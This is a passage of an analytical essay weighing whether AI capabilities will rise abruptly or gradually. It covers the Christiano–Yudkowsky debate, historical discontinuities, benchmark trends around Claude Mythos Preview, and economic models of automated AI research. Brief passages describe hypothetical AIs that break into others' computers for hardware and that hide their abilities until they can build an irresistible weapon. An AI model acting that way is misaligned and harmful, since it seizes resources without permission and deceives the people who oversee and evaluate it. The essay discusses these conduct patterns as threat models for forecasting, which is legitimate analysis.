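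Christiano argued that weaker versions of a valuable technology nearly always come first. If a company could build an AI that takes over the world, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one six months earlier, for perhaps half the money, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors therefore have a strong incentive to fund the weaker version first. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

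In a chat log with Christiano, Yudkowsky answers the essay section by section (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that earlier versions will exist but denies that their effects must be proportionate. He argues that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes.

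Such examples show that jumps happen, as Christiano agrees, but not that they are common, because a selection of famous inventions overrepresents them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the rarity of large discontinuities across technologies in general and examines whether anything makes AI an exception. It finds none of the proposed reasons convincing but treats the question as open.

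### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their brains have much the same layout. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors, and chimpanzees have built nothing similar. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no dramatic result, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. If AI developers keep enlarging their models, one increase in size might likewise matter far more than the others.

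Alexander rightly calls the comparison between the timing of evolution and of AI progress very forced, since a year of research doesn't correspond to a fixed number of years of evolution. The comparison can also be made to sound alarming, because humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution, and the same share of the history of AI, counted from the 1950s, is about one year.

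Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, so chimpanzees could have been a few simple changes away from being much better at technology without those changes ever evolving. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so they are unlikely to overlook a simple change that would make a model ten times more useful.

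AI Impacts instead suggests that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language, which lets groups accumulate discoveries. If so, the comparison is much weaker for language models, which already get many of those discoveries from their training text.

Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that the example still shows what is possible. Evolution adds genes slowly, so a modest addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to open up a vast range of new abilities at once. That seems right, but it shows only that such additions exist. AI developers may have already made theirs, or may make it over many steps. In 2008 Yudkowsky called the comparison a light suggestion. He noted that several million years leave time for many separate changes, and that if the decisive one was a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, AI might show no similar leap.

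### A missing insight

Intelligence may depend on one simple idea that nobody has found, and discovering it could turn a mediocre system into an extraordinary one. AI Impacts lists reasons to think such an idea exists, including that human intelligence evolved relatively quickly and that the mental steps needed to play Go might suffice for many other tasks. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaGo, which added little to the AI techniques of its day but broke the trend of progress in Go, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of proteins so well that it shocked specialists.

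AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused a large jump, so intelligence would have to be unusually simple even among simple inventions to cause one. Hanson made a similar point in 2008, writing that some systems are just a mass of details. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that general abilities have come from simpler designs than almost anyone expected, including him. But simple designs have not led to sudden progress. The transformer has remained the basis of language models for years, while thousands of changes to data, training and hardware have improved them.

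Rapid progress also means that an insight must be larger to count as a jump. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, an insight equal to ten years of progress would have to cut the computing needed for training by a factor of about 60 million. At threefold a year, the factor would still be 59,000. An idea that cut the computing needed a hundredfold would be a major discovery, but it would equal only about two and a half years of progress at the sixfold rate. It could still matter a great deal if it came just before AI could take over AI research.

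### A threshold of generality

One argument for an abrupt rise starts from the difference between a narrow system, such as a chess program, and a mind that can learn anything, including how to do AI research. If nothing very useful lies between the two, AI will have little effect until such a mind is built and a large effect soon afterwards. Christiano replied that if generality is so valuable, developers will accept slow, expensive or clumsy systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this quite plausible, but he doubted that a weak general system would stay weak for long once its owners gave it a hundred times the computing power.

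Language models have so far developed much as Christiano expected. They could attempt almost any written task long before they did many of them well. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and was much better, but it came nowhere near taking over. This doesn't rule out a narrower version of the argument for an abrupt rise. Current models may still lack the ability to keep inventing new concepts, correcting their own mistakes and building on the results indefinitely without human guidance. If that ability arrived all at once, research could accelerate suddenly even though the models were already general in other ways.

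Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, about one neutron in 22,000 remains after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the number grows 22,000-fold. A gradual change in the reactor therefore leads to a completely different outcome once this ratio passes 1.

However, a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. If each generation of AI took a month to design and train, doubling would take about 58 years. Crossing the threshold therefore gives an abrupt rise only if the generations are very short or the factor soon climbs well above 1. The comparison with a reactor doesn't establish either condition, and both depend on how AI research works.

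### Spare computing power

A new AI might also find a great deal of hardware available. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It could then rent more computers, or break into badly protected ones over the internet. He suggested that ten thousand times the hardware might make it only ten times faster, but that would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would benefit from the extra hardware.

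A related argument is that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the chips used for training could run many copies as soon as training ended. If one copy needs eight chips, a cluster of 10,000 chips could take the number of capable AI workers from zero to 1,250 in a day.

AI Impacts thinks this argument rests on a confusion. Any software can be copied cheaply to many machines, and a new audio player spreads this way without transforming anything, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Likewise, the 1,250 new copies would normally replace or join copies of the previous model. Copying can magnify a jump that has already happened for another reason, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

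Hardware is also less likely to sit idle as AI gets more valuable. AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware gives outsized gains, developers will already be using as much as they can get. Developers are certainly trying to get more. In a filing described by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure. A company could still move chips from customers to research. If research had a tenth of the company's chips, moving the rest there would give it ten times as many, but the company could do this only once and would lose its income.

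### The last missing skill

AI Impacts gives limited weight to another argument, about uneven skills. A self-driving car must reach the human level even at its weakest skill before it can safely replace human drivers everywhere, so by then it will probably be far better than a human at other skills, such as noticing cyclists. AI Impacts replies that technology seldom replaces a person all at once and usually takes over part of a job while people do the rest.

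That is true, but the last part can matter more than its size suggests. If a research task has ten steps that each take a person an hour, a machine that does nine of them in a minute each cuts the total from 600 minutes to 69, since the person still needs an hour for the tenth. If the machine can also do the tenth in a minute, the total falls to 10 minutes. Automating the last step gives about a sevenfold gain, almost as much as the roughly ninefold gain from automating the first nine.

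This fits the AI of 2026, which is far better at proofs and code than at judging which research is worth doing. If judgment is the last skill AI acquires, it could cause a large change in a short time, even without a leap in any single ability. The change would be less abrupt if judgment improved in stages. A model that chose well in half of cases, then in 80%, then in 95% would take over the tenth step gradually.

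### Fast and continuous

Many people who reject a jump still expect extremely fast economic change. Hanson, who argued for a gradual rise in 2008, thought the world economy might double every month in the next era of growth, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. If output went straight from its present pace to monthly doublings, no four-year doubling would come first, so his scenario would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was largely about whether one project would capture the gains.

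Christiano also expects AI to eventually improve extremely quickly. He thinks a slow takeoff would have greater effects sooner, because AI would already be transforming the world before it became superhuman. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. The two largely agree that progress will be very fast once AI is better than people at AI research, but they disagree about what AI will be able to do, and what the world will look like, shortly before then.

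Whether the rise is abrupt or gradual affects what people can prepare for. If systems slightly below the human level exist for some years first, researchers can test them and governments can watch their effects. If such systems exist for only a few weeks, any safety method has to work without an earlier trial. Yudkowsky doubted that a warning period would help much, pointing to Covid, when governments had plenty of warning and still did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

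How abrupt the rise looks also depends on which quantity people watch. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It gets a paper in a minor journal in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is constant, but anyone following the effects would see very little for years and then an upheaval.

### AI as normal technology

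Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether capable AI will change the economy quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills, organisations have to change how they work, and fields such as medicine demand evidence of safety. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods to suit electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, even if its capabilities rise fast.

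Yudkowsky accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He told Christiano that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval and production take up the rest of the time, and that regulators could keep excellent self-driving cars off the roads for years. He therefore expects world output to look ordinary until an AI becomes powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict ordinary output, so observing it is no reason to prefer either view.

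Another reply is that AI requires less rebuilding than electricity did, because an agent can use the same software, files and instructions as a human employee and can help with the reorganisation. Sales partly support this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. No company of their size has grown much faster. But $105 billion is only about 0.1% of world output, and an organisation such as a hospital can buy a tool more easily than it can reorganise around it.

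The argument about adoption is weakest when applied to AI companies. Their staff can use a new model before anyone else, don't need a regulator's approval, and know better than most people how to use it. Slow adoption in hospitals would delay the benefits of superintelligence to patients, but would hardly delay the research that leads to it. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that adoption will be slow in most of the economy and still be wrong about how soon much more capable systems will arrive.

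### Observations that would separate the views

AI revenue is relevant to the dispute because gradualists expect AI to earn enormous sums before it becomes superhuman. Christiano has suggested a way to use revenue to score the two views. Suppose those who expect an abrupt rise can predict only that general AI systems will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year just before it, with each tenfold step equally likely. Each step that revenue passes without an abrupt rise is then evidence against their view.

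Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's was $50 billion. The total, $131 billion, is a little over four of the six steps. On Christiano's assumptions, this should shift the odds towards a gradual rise by a factor of about three.

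One objection is that an abrupt rise implies nothing about what earlier systems will earn. It was also obvious long ago that AI could earn a billion dollars from translation and similar work, so revenue growth up to that point should hardly count as evidence for gradualism. If the range starts at $1 billion, the shift toward gradualism is only about twofold. That is still some evidence, and it will get stronger if revenue keeps rising. If their revenue tripled each year, the two companies would reach $10 trillion in about four years.

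World output, by contrast, is growing by about 3% a year, so no four-year doubling is under way. Completing one by the end of 2028 would take growth of about 37% in each of 2027 and 2028. If AI becomes powerful enough to double the economy within a year before the end of the decade, the takeoff could well count as fast by Christiano's own test, even if the abilities of AI models never left their trend. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* considers a similar possibility, a "silent" intelligence explosion that gets little attention from the rest of the world, but argues that the case for that path is not very compelling, partly because present systems already seem close to the kinds that could drive important changes.

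Measurements of the models themselves would give more direct evidence. A system that suddenly did far better than its predecessors at many unrelated tasks, after a modest change in design or computing power, would strongly support Yudkowsky's view. So would a lead that kept widening because the leading company's AI was improving itself faster than rivals could copy the improvements. If instead AI did most AI research for several years while abilities rose along a predictable curve and several companies stayed close together, his 2008 account would be very hard to defend.

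An AI that concealed its abilities could make all of these observations misleading. Alexander describes a system whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon no one could resist, so its best plan would be to seem harmless for a year. Its abilities would grow smoothly, but its test scores would level off and then jump.

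## Testing for sudden jumps in the record

If AI progress tends to come in sudden jumps, past jumps should show up in the measurements. Looking for them requires a definition of a jump clear enough that two people applying it to the same chart would mostly agree, and some idea of how often other technologies have jumped.

### How to size a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept updating until 2020, offers both. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the past trend, and gives its size in years of earlier progress. The procedure has four steps:

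1. Choose a measure with a history, such as the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day.
2. Fit a trend to the record before the advance, usually a straight line or an exponential curve.
3. Work out how many years the old trend would have needed to make the same gain.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last record.

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year. It stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

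AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years' progress as substantial and one of more than a hundred years' progress as large. Many old records are so sparse or erratic that a point far above the trend line is weak evidence of a jump, so a researcher also judges whether each jump clearly broke an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that pass this test robust.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

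AI Impacts applied this to 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ships, bridges, explosives and book production. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, but judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
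| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
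| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks for what these events share. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor both came with a major change in basic science. Several other jumps were in qualities that few people had been trying hard to improve. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, but its main purpose was to frighten Parisians, and the *Great Eastern* lost money for years because nobody needed a ship that big. Across the survey, trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. AI developers work hard to improve the abilities that benchmarks test, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps in AI scores than in ship size.

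About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, and on average each trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any year. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

### Different measures, different verdicts

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while ships took over a week to cross. For a 140-character message, the cable was two thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but for a message of more than about 1,400 words, it was slower than a ship. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost is weak.

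The choice of trend line can matter just as much. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. If the earlier trend was exponential, these rounded figures make the jump equal to 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate, not far from AI Impacts' estimate. If it was linear, they make the jump equal to three million years. For the *Great Eastern*, the usual curves give a jump of about 400 years. But the navy's ships had been growing along a hyperbola, and on that curve the jump is 11 or 13 years.

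An analyst also has to decide when an old trend has ended. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* keeps the old trend after one surprising advance and starts a new one at the third point of an apparently faster period. This rule is sensible, but an advance that looks like a jump when it happens can look like part of an ordinary trend a year later.

### Applying the test to AI

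Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The best chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend is noticeable. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. That finding is weak because the competition AlexNet won had been running for just two years.

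Ten years is also a strange threshold for a field that moves this fast, where people argue about jumps of months. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be a gain of 140 points at once, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

GPT-4 stands out among the early models because, after OpenAI released it in March 2023, it stayed at the top of the index for about a year. No later model has held first place that long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A long lead can result from a big step forward or from rivals being slow to catch up.

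### Emergent abilities

Language models once seemed to offer much clearer examples of sudden jumps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two papers from 2022. In those papers, Ganguli and colleagues and Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities can appear abruptly as models get larger and are hard to predict from smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abruptness may partly come from how the abilities were scored.

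For example, a model might get credit for a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task requires several correct steps in a row, a model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 50% to 80% seems to have learned almost nothing. A further 19 points per step then raise its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 90%. Anyone who had scored single steps would have seen the improvement coming.

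This was a good reply, and the 2022 claim no longer counts for much as evidence of a jump. But a customer who needs all ten steps done correctly still sees a useless tool become useful in a short time. The smooth measure helps only if someone was already tracking it.

In recent work on whole series of models, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four capability measures. The speed-up seems to come from reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. It doesn't by itself show a sudden jump, because progress can also accelerate smoothly.

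### The MIT study of workplace tasks

Mertens and colleagues, most of them at MIT, asked whether AI is likely to go quickly from nearly always failing at workers' tasks to nearly always succeeding. They call this a "crashing wave". In the opposite pattern, a "rising tide", the success rate rises gradually on short and long tasks together.

They began with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 such tasks and had five models from a set of 41 attempt each example. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, but as only minimally sufficient.

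About 60% of the answers scored 7 or more, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points from 60%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the slope in METR's original data is four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower the rate from 60% to about 34%. When the curve is steep, a modest improvement moves a whole band of tasks from likely failure to likely success, whereas on a flat curve it raises the success rate slightly for all tasks.

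The leading models did improve in that way. Their success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones. Progress looks much faster when the same data are expressed as the length of task that models could do at a given success rate, which doubled every 2.7 months, or grew about 22-fold a year. But success falls so little as tasks get longer that a 22-fold gain in length corresponds to only about eight percentage points of success. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to quote success rates.

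They considered several explanations for the difference from METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, and errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap, typically a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of work matters more. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, while a memo can be acceptable in many ways.

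The study has serious limits as evidence about superintelligence. Each task had to fit in a single prompt with all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. This excludes opening files, running software and going back and forth with colleagues, the parts that make long tasks difficult. The data also stop in 2025. And since only five models attempted each example, a sudden leap on one kind of task might not show up in the average over thousands of tasks. The study is good evidence that AI is getting better at short written work across many occupations without sudden surges, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that work alone for days.

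### Was Claude Mythos Preview above trend?

The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. Anthropic scored it on an in-house version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The model scored above the steady upward trend of the company's previous best models.

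To measure the change, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between them. If the break comes at the model just before Mythos Preview, the later line runs through only two points, which is too few to tell a faster pace from a single leap. Anthropic acknowledged that the error bars were large because few of its benchmarks were still hard enough for the model. It also said it didn't know whether the change would last. After interviewing the people involved, it credited the gains it could identify to human research.

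*How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical blog post from May 2026, tried other trend lines. The table shows its estimates alongside one for cyber skills that Epoch AI published in June.

| Scores used | Months ahead of trend | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 | not given |
| Public ECI, rebuilt from published scores | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with some benchmarks swapped or added | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
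| Anthropic's scores converted to the public scale | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber skills | 7 | 3 to 13 |

Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent work, while mathematics has more influence on the public index. That may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic's own scores still give a lead of under two months when converted to the public scale. The trend lines also differ, because Anthropic's chart contains only its own models. A company can improve greatly on its earlier models while moving only slightly ahead of its rivals.

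At 14 points a year, a month of progress is little more than one point on the ECI, so a single benchmark can change whether a model appears to be a sudden jump. In the version with added benchmarks, removing one coding test, SWE-bench Pro, would lower Mythos Preview's score by 0.9 points. An older test, SWE-bench Verified, puts the model ten months ahead, but OpenAI had found at least 16.4% of its problems to be faulty. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers in training. The blog post also dates Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their general release, which makes it look further ahead than consistent dating would.

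In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thinks that nobody should be surprised by a leap, because the model is larger than Anthropic's earlier ones and should benefit from its size as well as from the passage of time. This would explain a leap but doesn't show that there wasn't one. It also suggests that the leap would be a one-off unless Anthropic kept making its models larger at the same rate.

The case for a jump is strongest in cyber skills. The May post pooled several tests and found a lead of less than a month for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used about fifteen benchmarks, including new and harder ones, and found a lead of about seven months, compared with about three for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, some of the earlier tests were too easy to separate the two models, and others used an early version of Mythos Preview. In three of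 ten attempts, the version that partners received completed a simulated network attack that no other model had completed.

Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if they had been used as heavily. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw.

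This evidence supports a lead of at most a month or two in general ability, and perhaps half a year in writing exploits. That would be a small jump even by the standards of chess programs. The follow-up model, Mythos 5, showed no sign of another jump. When Anthropic released it in June, the company described its ability at AI research as "on the expected trendline of improvement".

### A leap or a steeper slope

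A model can be far ahead of an old trend without any sudden jump. Suppose progress runs at 1.9 times its former pace. After one year, models have made 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, which puts them 0.9 years ahead of the old trend. If a developer releases a model every three months, each release adds only about 2.7 months to that lead.

| End of year | Lead after one 0.9-year leap, then the old pace | Lead at 1.9 times the old pace |
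| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |

After one year, a sudden jump and a steeper slope reach the same level, so we can distinguish them only with results from later models. The difference matters a lot for forecasts because a jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

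METR's time horizons look like the right-hand column. Their doubling time fell from seven months over 2019–2025 to 3.6 months in the latest measurement, a 1.9-fold speedup that no single model accounts for.

The first reasoning models show how easily a sudden jump can be confused with a faster trend. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 about three months later. Models without this kind of reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year, so the increase equalled a year of progress at their pace and put o1 nine months ahead of their trend. On the trend of 14 points a year that has held since, o1 was only two months ahead. Nobody could have known in December 2024 which trend to use. The scores are also uncertain, since the 90% interval for o1-mini alone is five points wide.

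Sudden jumps and changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace found sharp changes in the rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a confirmed jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards too.

### Why a smooth record can't rule out a later jump

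The record of AI progress is short, with METR's series covering about seven years. Even if a jump had a 20% chance of happening each year, seven years without one would not be especially surprising. The chance may also change, for example when AI starts to do most AI research, and there are no data from that situation yet.

Much longer records of gradual progress have ended in a sudden jump. Explosives improved slowly for a thousand years before the atomic bomb in 1945. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic at four times their speed. Aeroplanes had also improved gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes took another sixteen years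 to gain the range, so sixteen years of gains in speed appeared in the transatlantic record all at once.

AI could produce a jump in the same way, if research sped up sharply once models no longer needed a person to do the last step.

The test also doesn't work for entirely new abilities. A measure that has always been zero has no past rate, so its first positive value would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts deals with such cases separately, arguing that an important new ability would also show up in some broader measure, such as how well a system turns resources into profit. That is plausible, but the broader measure may not move until the ability is already in use.

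*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, another page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. But even if the trend never breaks, nobody knows which events in the world correspond to which heights on the line.

People can calculate some thresholds in advance. A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so it must gain enough speed early on to cover the whole distance. Crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots. Grace points out that anyone who had compared the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes in the early 1950s could have predicted a jump in the speed of weapons. Rockets were improving faster, and they needed to go far faster than any aeroplane could.

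## Calculating whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

Good's argument left out how quickly improvements get harder to find. Automated AI research would keep accelerating only if AI got better at the research faster than the research got harder, and people can try to calculate in advance whether that would happen.

### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objection

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a missing premise, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises about elevenfold after 25 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting point.

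Chalmers expected opponents to attack this premise, and he defended it with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing was only fairly slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. The example gives the premise some support, but Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered. The same advantage might achieve much less in a field where others have already found the best ideas.

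David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues this point in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling at its usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that in several fields, including chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

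The figures on chips are good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but they don't rule out automated research that keeps accelerating. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, so it doubled about 20 times in four decades, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If the chips had done the research themselves, and doubling their density had doubled the research effort, each doubling would have supplied far more effort than the next one needed. Diminishing returns stop an acceleration only if the difficulty grows faster than the supply of research.

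The chess example has a different problem, which is that "proportionate" means little until someone chooses a unit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third each year. Most of the recent calculations therefore use algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit.

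### The Jones model and its three regimes

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 of how research effort turns into better technology. Applied to AI, it is:

monthly gain in efficiency = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same research effort produces.

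With a fixed human staff, 1% more efficiency raises the monthly gain by (1 − β)%. This percentage response is called an elasticity. If AI does some of the research, better efficiency also raises *R*, which raises the monthly gain further. The total elasticity counts both effects. If people add no staff, chips or other outside inputs, percentage growth fades when the total elasticity is below 1, stays constant when it is exactly 1, and keeps rising when it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the last case a self-sustaining acceleration.

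Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, slightly faster than growth of six times a year.

| Total elasticity | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months | 81 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |

At 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and at 1.2 it takes 13% less time. If the value stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after 31 months. Cunningham and his co-authors use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

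Progress can be fast even when the elasticity is below 1. If automation suddenly made research ten times as fast, the first doubling of efficiency would take 12 days, and at an elasticity of 0.8 the first ten doublings would take about eight months. Growth would slow throughout those months, but efficiency would still rise a thousandfold, which takes more than six years at a rate of three times a year. The total elasticity determines whether the acceleration would sustain itself, but the size of the initial speed-up can matter just as much.

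### What one point of ability has to add

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into three quantities that people could measure separately. Progress in ability keeps accelerating if

return to research × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency rises, in the long run, for each 1% rise in research effort. In the Jones model it equals λ/β. The estimate divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency was tripling each year and research effort was growing about as fast, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or about 1.

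The estimate of how strongly ability responds to efficiency uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models trained with twice the compute tend to score about 4.5 points higher, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Assuming better algorithms help as much as more compute does, the response of ability to efficiency is also 6.5, so one extra ECI point takes about 17% more efficiency.

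Nobody has good evidence on how much one ECI point adds to research effort, so they calculate how much it would have to add. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15%. With a return of 1, each further point takes about 15% more research effort than the last, so gaining a point has to increase research effort by that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

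They then make a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. For Opus 4.8, they use a fourfold uplift reported by Anthropic's own staff. Spread over 16 points, this gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% a point. The product of the three quantities is then 0.56, well short of 1. Reaching 15% a point would have taken a twelvefold uplift.

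### How one assumption reverses the verdict

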